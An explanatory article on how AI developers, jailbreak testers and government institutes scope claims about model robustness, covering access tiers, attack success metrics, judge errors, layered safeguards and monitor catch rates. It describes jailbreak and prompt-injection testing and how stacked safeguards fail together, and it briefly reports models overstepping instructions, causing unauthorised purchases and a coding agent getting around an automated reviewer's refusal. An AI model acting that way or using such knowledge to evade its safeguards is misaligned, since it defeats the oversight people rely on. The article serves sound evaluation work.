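# How system cards, jailbreak arenas and government pre-deployment tests scope claims about AI model robustness

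## What a claim about robustness has to specify

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, for example for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to help anyway. Robustness is how well a model's safeguards hold when people try to find jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, says full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

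Developers report on robustness in system cards, which they release with each major model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Academics publish attacks and leaderboards, and some companies run arenas where outsiders try to bypass models' safeguards. Government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release.

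In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the time of GPT-5 about attacking models for AISI, Xander Davies remarked that system cards, academic reports and Twitter posts "sort of point in different directions". Breaking a model looks very easy on Twitter and really hard in some company papers. Both can be right about the same model, because developers concentrate their effort on a few kinds of misuse. AISI's testers needed hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only minutes on other harms. A system card can therefore report strong protection in biology while a screenshot on Twitter shows the same model being toxic.

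Alongside jailbreaks, the same documents often cover prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose intent the attacker works against. A jailbreaking user defies the model's designer, while an injector turns the system against its own user, perhaps to steal files or send unauthorized emails. A good score on one kind of attack is no evidence about the other. Usage varies, though, and OpenAI also calls it "direct" prompt injection when users try to override a developer's instructions, keeping "indirect" for the hidden kind.

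### The safeguard stack

The safeguard stack is all the measures meant to keep a user from getting harmful output. GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, has a fairly full stack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes layers that a request meets roughly in this order.

The first safeguard is refusal training, which is part of the model itself. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen inputs, outputs or the model's internal activations. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers scan for patterns that tend to precede harmful text. When they detect one, the system pauses the reply while another check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content, and passes anything relevant to a slower "safety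 reasoner" that can block the response. After the conversation, OpenAI may review the account, restrict it or ban it. Vetted researchers can apply for trusted access, which permits more dual-use work. Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft.

Anthropic has a similar list for Claude Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function instead. System safeguards stop attackers who already have access, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear.

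One model can have several stacks. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day with the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer. We can't say how robust the model is here without specifying which product we mean.

The strength of a stack of safeguards is also hard to infer from tests of its layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacked seven safeguards individually and on shared inputs. Four of the seven let the underlying model's own response through on nearly every adversarial prompt. The safeguards also tended to fail on the same harmful requests, mostly because some requests are easier to jailbreak whatever the defence. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates, as if they failed independently, would therefore make such a stack look safer than it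 is. The paper recommends testing the assembled configuration, which seems sound.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker's access tier determines which layers matter. Each row below gives the attacker more control than the one above it.

| Access tier | What the attacker controls | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The text and files sent to the model | The full stack |
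| API (access from a program) | Also the developer's instructions, some settings and the number of automated attempts | Refusal training, classifiers and account enforcement, with a poorer view of who the end user is |
| Prefill | Also the opening words of the model's reply | The same layers, but refusal training starts at a disadvantage |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model on chosen examples | Whatever the host screens; refusal training may be gone |
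| Weights | Everything | Refusal training, until the attacker removes it |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. OpenAI varies its enforcement thresholds by product. A business that serves many users through the API can attach an identifier to each one, which lets OpenAI act against a single user. Without identifiers, OpenAI has less information to act on.

The available tiers also change over time. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic once promoted prefill as a way to control the format of answers. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software maker Agno. A prefill test run on an older Claude model therefore cannot be repeated on these newer ones. All open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still allow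 prefill.

Two experiments give a sense of how much the lower tiers matter. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports attacks on two open-weight models through a commercial fine-tuning service. The attack failed with fewer than five training steps, but with ten steps and ten tries per request, it succeeded on every request put to the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS in one of the settings tested. The experiments don't show what a closed developer's own screening of fine-tuning jobs would catch.

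*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) compared an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a copy hardened by a defence called SEAM. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of harmful requests, the ordinary model complied with 13% of requests and the hardened one with 2%. A simple prefill raised these figures to 20% and 6%, and editing the weights raised them to 85% and 73%. SEAM therefore reduced compliance about sixfold when there was no attack, but only slightly after the weights were edited.

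Two models can also swap places in a robustness ranking depending on whether they are tested through an API or from their published weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers of models A and B both sell API access and publish their weights. Through each API, a tester sends the same 1,000 jailbreak attempts, one for each of 1,000 harmful requests. Model A's refusal training stops only 600, but its classifiers catch 380 of the remaining 400, so 20 attempts (2%) succeed. Model B's refusal training stops 900, but its classifiers catch only 20 of the remaining 100, so 80 (8%) succeed. Attacks through the API therefore succeed four times as often against B as against A. If the tester instead ran the published weights without the classifiers, 400 attempts (40%) would succeed against A and 100 (10%) against B.

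An attacker now downloads both models and runs the same 1,000 attempts on a private computer, with no classifiers. This time 400 attempts (40%) succeed against A and 100 (10%) against B, so B looks four times as robust as A, although neither model has changed. If the attacker then removes the refusal training, both models may comply with nearly every request, which would make the comparison much less useful.

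### What the evaluator can reach

Testers often have access that no attacker has, and readers easily confuse the two. For one set of cybersecurity tests, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out what the models could do at full strength. If a model breaks into a simulated network under these conditions, nobody has jailbroken it, and the result measures capability rather than robustness. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI evaluated GPT-5.5's safeguards separately from its hacking ability for this reason, and stressed that the capability results need not reflect what ordinary users can access.

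Developers also report results from configurations that differ from the public product. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured Astra's biological capabilities with the production classifiers off, and for some tests used a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses. These were pre-release versions, so they may also differ from the public release in other ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) labels some hacking results as coming from the company's trusted-access programme, "not the default production configuration". People tend to omit such labels when they repeat the results.

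Extra access can also make a safeguard test harder to pass. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and four outside firms could see which stage of the safeguard stack had blocked an attempt. If testers find no jailbreak even with such help, that is better evidence of robustness than if they had failed without it, but any jailbreak they do find is weaker evidence that an ordinary user would have found it.

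*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for external evaluators: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. Publishers would make their robustness claims much clearer just by stating which level evaluators had.

### Counting successes

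The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. The name hides at least three quantities.

- Per attempt, it is the share of all individual tries that succeed.
- Per request, it is the share of harmful requests on which at least one try succeeds, out of some fixed number.
- Per model, it is the share of tested models that attackers managed to break at all.

An attack's success rate per request rises with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 tries per request, while the second was scored on a single output. By the formula, an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at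 least once in 392, so the two published rates don't show which attack is better.

An average per-attempt success rate does not determine the per-request rate. An average of 20% could mean that a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 20% of requests succeed at least once in 49 tries. If instead every request succeeds a fifth of the time, almost 100% do. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 models, where changing the sampling settings left the one-try rate at about 20% over most of the range while the best-of-49 rate climbed.

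Two valid measurements of a model's robustness can differ widely, as Astra's results for indirect prompt injection show. In OpenAI's internal test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.21%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated an ASR of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% each would give about 3%, so the number of attempts explains part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from different attacks and scenarios.

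The per-model rate is the coarsest measure. In their summary of Davies's talk, the organisers credit AISI with a "100% jailbreak success rate across frontier models". This means that the team had broken every model it tried, not that every attempt worked or that the work was easy.

A claim about robustness also has to specify what counts as a successful jailbreak. A "universal jailbreak" is a reusable one, but there is no agreed threshold for how broadly it must work. Anthropic uses the term for a jailbreak that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses it for one that works across many requests, potentially in unrelated domains. A developer could truthfully report no universal jailbreaks under one definition and some under the other. Anthropic also sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that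 are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak that unblocks only those requests gets past the safeguards without producing anything dangerous, and publishers can reasonably disagree about whether to count it.

A robustness claim also has to specify the judge, usually another AI model, which marks each reply as harmful or safe. If *a* is the true attack success rate (ASR), *t* the share of real successes the judge catches and *f* the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes, the expected reported ASR is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3 for the first model, its reported ASR is 60%. If *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the second, its reported ASR is 46%, a 14-point difference due entirely to the judge.

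### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim must specify the model version and date, the safeguard configuration, the access tier, the harm domain, the type of attack and the effort behind it, the definition of success, and who or what judges it. AISI wants developers to first state what the safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they have in mind, and what assumptions they are making.

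A claim about robustness has to specify whether the attacks were static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning changed in response to the target. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their result refutes a claim that a defence cannot be beaten, but a developer who claims only that a defence is hard to beat needs a test that records the resources an attack uses.

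OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It leaves out details needed to interpret these figures, most of which are in the system card published two days later.

| Part of the claim | Astra's 91.5% |
|---|---|
| Version and date | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Safeguards | The model alone, without production classifiers |
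| Access tier | Prompts sent directly to the model; no product named |
| Harm domain | Cybersecurity |
| Attack and effort | A static set of prompts, written by AI attackers to jailbreak earlier GPT models |
| Success | The share of attacks that the model refused, with a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4% |
| Judge | Not named in the section on jailbreaks |

The row on attacks changes the comparison most. The prompts came from attackers instructed to beat older GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them, and OpenAI calls the lower scores of its older models "expected". Some of the 32-point gap is real improvement and some comes from the choice of prompts, but the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

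## How developers test their own models in system cards

Developers test the robustness of their own models in two main ways. They can send a model a fixed set of harmful prompts and score the replies, for example by counting refusals. StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, instead grades how specific and convincing each reply is. Developers can also have people and programs search for jailbreaks. They then report the effort involved in hours, attempts, bounties or computing time. Scores from a fixed set are easy to compare because every model gets the same prompts. A search is closer to what a determined attacker does, but two searches are rarely similar enough to compare.

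OpenAI used both methods for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. It released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out later that month.

### Scores on fixed prompts

Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks comes from a test that also covered four other categories. OpenAI later repeated the test on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts that each model refused without the help of classifiers or other production safeguards.

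| Harm category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The scores in the first two columns are low partly because the prompts were chosen for having beaten older models. Suppose, for example, that two models are equally robust, and each fails on its own random 10% of a pool of 10,000 jailbreaks. If a tester keeps only the 1,000 jailbreaks that beat the first model, the first model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 900. Real jailbreaks often work on several models, which makes the effect smaller. OpenAI could have measured the effect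 by having attackers write prompts against Astra and trying those on the older models, but it reports no such test.

Comparisons within the GPT-6 family are fairer, because the prompts weren't written to beat any of these three models. Of the high-risk biology prompts, 26.2% succeeded against Luna and 2.7% against Astra, so customers who choose Luna, the cheapest model, get much less reliable refusals. In cybersecurity, however, Luna did better than Sol, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate.

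Astra's training included attacks of this kind, so it might have learned to recognise the style of particular attackers rather than harmful requests in general. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. It published only the combined scores, but these limit how badly Astra could have done on the unfamiliar half. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber prompts overall, so even if it refused every familiar one, it must have refused 83% of the unfamiliar ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of 96.4% for severe biology. Both minimums are good results, though 83% would be noticeably less impressive than 91.5%.

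The published intervals are about as wide as expected from a few hundred prompts per category. Samples of that size are easily enough to distinguish Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to show that failures are very rare. If a model refused all of 400 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be useful to an attacker who can send thousands of prompts.

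#### The same model on easier prompts

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks in the table. In another test of severe biology refusals, also without classifiers, it scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety, and Astra scored 0.998. OpenAI drew the prompts for that test from synthetic data, red-teaming and real conversations, and did not select them for having beaten earlier models. The size of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra therefore depends on the prompts. It was 88 percentage points on the jailbreaks and 5.5 on the second set.

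Developers also need to score models on harmless requests, since a model can get a high refusal score by refusing everything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both scores for biology. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking had nearly the same safety score on severe requests, 0.961 and 0.958, but GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.5 only about 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%, with a slight loss of safety. Astra then made large gains in safety while refusing about 2%.

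Scores also depend on who decides what a model should refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its own test, BioTIER, on Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Safeguards are unlikely to make Astra less safe, so the gap between 82.9% and OpenAI's 0.998 without them presumably comes from different prompts and a different view of which requests the model should refuse. SecureBio also counted a reply as a refusal if AI judges found that it didn't substantively answer the question.

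To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, which none of these tests does, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The method helps predict what ordinary users will see, but it provides little information about attackers, who are a tiny share of the traffic and do not write ordinary prompts.

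#### When a test wears out

Fixed prompts stop being informative once models refuse nearly all of them. OpenAI's older prompt injection tests show how quickly this can happen. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649 on attacks hidden in connected services and 0.423 on a harder set involving search and function calls. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on the first set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 on the second. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired both, saying that recent models had saturated them. Retiring the second set at 0.910 seems a bit early, since most companies would worry about attacks that succeed about one time in eleven.

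The replacement relies on GPT-Red, an AI attacker that OpenAI trained to discover new strategies by playing against other models. Astra's 99.79% resistance to indirect injection is up from 96.23%, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so it is a less demanding test than an attacker they weren't trained against. Gray Swan's estimate of the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of only about three, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

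Astra improved on both tests, but much more on the one that resembled its training. Gray Swan's test counts 15 attempts instead of one, but that doesn't explain why the improvement there is much smaller. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a factor of 3.5.

### Attackers that adapt

OpenAI also tests models against adaptive attacks that run over several turns of conversation and are derived from its internal red-teaming exercises. The scoring is deliberately strict, and a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. This is closer to real misuse, since an attacker can usually keep trying and needs only one success.

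Failing a model for a single harmful reply also makes the test sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives unsafe help would still fail about 39% of 50-attempt tests, since 0.99^50 is about 0.61. OpenAI acknowledges that both the model and the grader have to be robust when many attempts are allowed, and expects scores to vary more there.

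On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors, and OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive". Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI says the attackers were quite different from those it used in training, which makes this better evidence of general robustness than the static scores. The test still covers only the model, though. A classifier may flag a conversation that succeeds against Astra, and the score doesn't measure how often that would happen.

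### Reporting effort instead of a score

OpenAI tested the whole safeguard stack of GPT-5.6 with an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, it would cost about $1 million, which a government could afford but most criminals could not.

OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. It counted an attack as successful only if the model completed the task, which could mean getting past the safeguards across hundreds of actions. The setup gave three results:

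- With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore cost the model almost none of its ability.
- With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks.
- After OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards against it, the attack succeeded on none.

This is more informative than asking whether a model will answer one forbidden question. OpenAI argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so it worries less about a jailbreak that works on a single task. Arithmetic partly supports this argument. If a jailbreak passes each step 99% of the time and a single block ends the task, it will get through 200 steps only 13% of the time. An attacker who can start again after each block will do better, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

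The fall from 10.0% to 0% shows that OpenAI fixed a jailbreak it already knew about, but not how long another search of the same size would take to find a new one. It might not take long, since the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of the same safeguards, often within hours.

#### Why a smaller total can mean more testing

OpenAI reports an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra, down from 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the two figures can't be used to tell which model it tested harder. The Astra figure covers one measured portion of the automated red-teaming, and counts only the computing time of the model under attack, not that of the attackers or any helper models. The GPT-5.6 figure is a total for "compute effort", with no breakdown of what it includes. OpenAI also says that newer attackers such as GPT-Red get more testing out of the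 same computing time.

OpenAI first tested Astra with previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on established ones. None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. New searches did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place and continues to test them, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were, how broadly they worked or how long each took to find. Those would have been the most helpful numbers in the section for judging how hard Astra is to break.

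Four private red-teaming firms also tested each model. They began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026 and spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything the firms found. In Astra, the firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria.

However, the two cards use different criteria. To count as universal against GPT-5.6, an attack had to produce forbidden output on multiple examples, and OpenAI then checked promising attacks on longer tasks. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocked, then whether it made the model less capable. Astra's clean result may reflect better safeguards, stricter criteria or both. Astra's card does not give the number of jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria or the total hours the four firms spent.

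#### What zero jailbreaks can establish

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

The figure of 198,000 attempts makes the result sound stronger than it is. The attempts are not independent, because testers use the result of one attempt to adjust the next. At 116 attempts an hour, many seem likely to be small variations on one idea. Finding a universal jailbreak also depends more on having the right idea than on making many attempts, so a tester with the wrong idea can fail any number of times.

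Hours are a better unit. Suppose testers of this skill find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. Finding none in 1,700 hours would then rule out, at 95% confidence, an average of less than about 570 hours per jailbreak. Needing that many hours is a substantial barrier for a lone attacker, but this is a much weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak exists". The assumption of a constant rate is also generous, because someone with a new method may need a few hours where everyone before needed hundreds.

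The result also covers only universal jailbreaks, so testers could have got answers to individual forbidden questions without changing it. Whether this matters depends on the harm. A single reply may be enough for someone who wants one dangerous fact, but someone who needs help with every stage of making a weapon has to keep getting past the safeguards.

### Settings that change the result

Most current models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys and capability evaluations at the highest, and that most results in its cards come from offline runs rather than live use. It presumably chose these settings to test the worst case for each. OpenAI says reasoning helps models resist attempts to bypass safety rules, so a model should be easiest to jailbreak when it reasons least, and it should be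 most capable of hacking when it reasons most.

This is a sensible precaution, but a card's jailbreak score and hacking score may then describe the same model at different settings. An attacker who wants the strongest hacking help will choose the highest setting, and the jailbreak score doesn't directly measure refusals at that setting.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to overstep its instructions comes partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts. It therefore reports results at maximum effort for several of Astra's alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour that no user asked for. OpenAI doesn't state a reasoning setting in the section on static jailbreaks, so readers have to assume it followed its general practice.

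#### Classifiers can hide a weaker model

OpenAI usually tests refusals with the classifiers off, and its next release shows why that is a good idea. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 2026, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

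SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar problem. On October 26, SecureBio got access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. One of its tests asks for help evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. An early version with the biology classifiers off rarely refused, unlike earlier models SecureBio had tested in the same way. Versions with full production safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

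If SecureBio had tested only the production system, it would have seen perfect refusals before and after the fix. The model would have reached the public with one working layer instead of two on this task, and nobody could have known from the results. Conversely, a reader who saw only the early result from testing without classifiers might wrongly conclude that ordinary users could get this help.

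The same distinction applies to Anthropic's cards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which version 5.2 has since replaced, share one model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. On its standard safety tests, however, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai, its consumer site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so the public product might not have become worse on single requests.

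Classifiers can also change which model answers. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they route it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who gets a helpful reply may therefore have bypassed Opus 4.8's refusals, not Fable 5's. Counting that as a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be misleading, so testers need to record which model wrote each reply.

#### How well the monitors themselves do

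OpenAI also tests its monitoring system separately, on examples chosen to be difficult. For GPT-5.6, it reports the share of high-risk cases that the system caught.

| Domain | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how the three columns relate. If the first two show separate checks on the same conversations, the checks seem to miss many of the same ones. In cybersecurity, one check misses 25.1% of cases and the other 20.2%. If they were independent, both would miss the same case only about 5% of the time, so together they would catch about 95%. The overall figure is 80.6%, barely better than checking replies alone. In biology the second check helps more, but the overall figure is still below the almost 99% that independent checks would reach.

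The table also lacks a false-alarm rate. A monitor can catch everything by flagging everything, so these figures alone can't show whether the system is good. The same problem applies to OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI admits that the safeguards can hinder harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, but it gives no figure for how much harmless activity they block.

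#### Who the user is

Astra's behaviour depends heavily on the account. OpenAI offers vetted security professionals a more permissive version called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that under standard access, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw can be used in an attack. Under Daybreak Blue, it completes 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the rates are 7.4% and 76.9%. The difference is intentional, since defenders need this help. But an attacker who steals a vetted account gets a far more permissive model than the one most robustness figures apply to, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

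Daybreak Blue doesn't unlock everything, though. In a separate test that used arbitrary cyber requests, vetted users would have got full help with just 3.5% of them. The restrictions therefore loosen only for particular kinds of work.

#### Instructions and test versions

Instructions given to models can also change how they compare. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended harm in simulated office work, for example by making an unauthorised purchase. Without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol caused such harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the instructions that users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, which reduced Astra's advantage from more than fivefold to less than threefold. Although this isn't a jailbreak test, it's a good example for jailbreak tests to follow because OpenAI reports results both with and without the safeguard,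 in this case the instructions.

Finally, the tests change. One of OpenAI's alignment tests checks whether a coding agent tries to get around a refusal from an automated reviewer. In the original Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI used a slightly updated test and the figure was 7.3%. OpenAI also says that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, because policies, graders and datasets all change. A card that tests two OpenAI models together is therefore a better basis for comparing them than separate scores from each model's launch.

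### Which kinds of access the cards cover

The table shows the jailbreak testing in OpenAI's two cards for each access tier an attacker might have. "Not stated" means that the robustness and safeguards sections report no such test.

| Access tier | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Tested indirectly, through a special API built to mirror the product | Not stated |
| API | Tested, with information about the safeguards that customers don't get | Tested, with information about the safeguards that customers don't get |
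| Prefill | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated |
| Weights | Not stated | Not stated |

Even the row for the API covers interfaces with different monitoring. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra that looks for harmful actions the user never requested. It doesn't apply this monitor to the Chat Completions interface, and on the Responses interface it can't automatically pause a conversation if the customer sends each request without a persistent record. The monitor targets the model's own misbehaviour rather than jailbreaks, but a card that reports one result for "the API" could easily hide similar differences in other safeguards.

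The last three rows are less damning than they may seem. If customers can't prefill a model's replies or fine-tune it, testing those attacks has little bearing on what customers can do. It would still help if OpenAI marked each tier as "not offered" or "not tested", because the difference matters a lot when assessing risk. OpenAI relies on keeping the weights from being stolen, and describes encryption, access controls and monitoring to prevent this. Neither card includes an estimate of how long Astra's or GPT-5.6's refusals would last if the weights were stolen.

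## How developers compare their models with their rivals'

Comparing models from different companies requires running the same test on each, and the tester is often the developer of one of them. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Some developers also chart rivals' scores beside their own in their system cards, most often for prompt injection.

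### The 2025 exercise

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can answer with or without reasoning, and usually left reasoning on. Anthropic tested the models behind ChatGPT at the time, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI (2025) ran all its Claude tests through a public API. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with testing, though OpenAI doesn't list them. The results therefore mainly reflect the models' training, and ordinary customers may have had more protection. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the special access was temporary and that Anthropic revoked it soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use.

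#### OpenAI's tests of Claude

Three of OpenAI's tests covered the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, should outrank the user's. In two tests, the system prompt contained a secret and the user tried to extract it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score of 1.000 on the easier test, and the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini on the harder one. In the third test, a user pressed the model over several turns to break a rule in the system prompt. Claude did best on this test, slightly ahead of o3.

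The third result is weaker evidence than it looks because human red-teamers had found those prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on Claude. OpenAI said Claude's strong result was expected for this reason.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI used a version of StrongREJECT with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The main score averages only the worst tenth of a model's replies. If a model gives fully harmful replies to 3% of prompts and harmless ones to the rest, its ordinary average is 0.97, but its score on the worst tenth is 0.70. This scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. A model that gives only harmless replies would also score 0.70 if the grader wrongly marked 3% of them as fully harmful.

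The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI reviewed many of the failures by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. The grader tended to fail replies that steered the user towards something harmless without bluntly refusing, and this lowered Claude's scores the most. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide discriminatory motives from tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused and then listed lawful criteria, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria and outlined the landlord's legal duties without first refusing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models, even allowing for such errors.

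Some of Claude's successes were also doubtful. It resisted several attacks in less common languages, apparently because it didn't understand them. A later model with better language skills might lose that protection.

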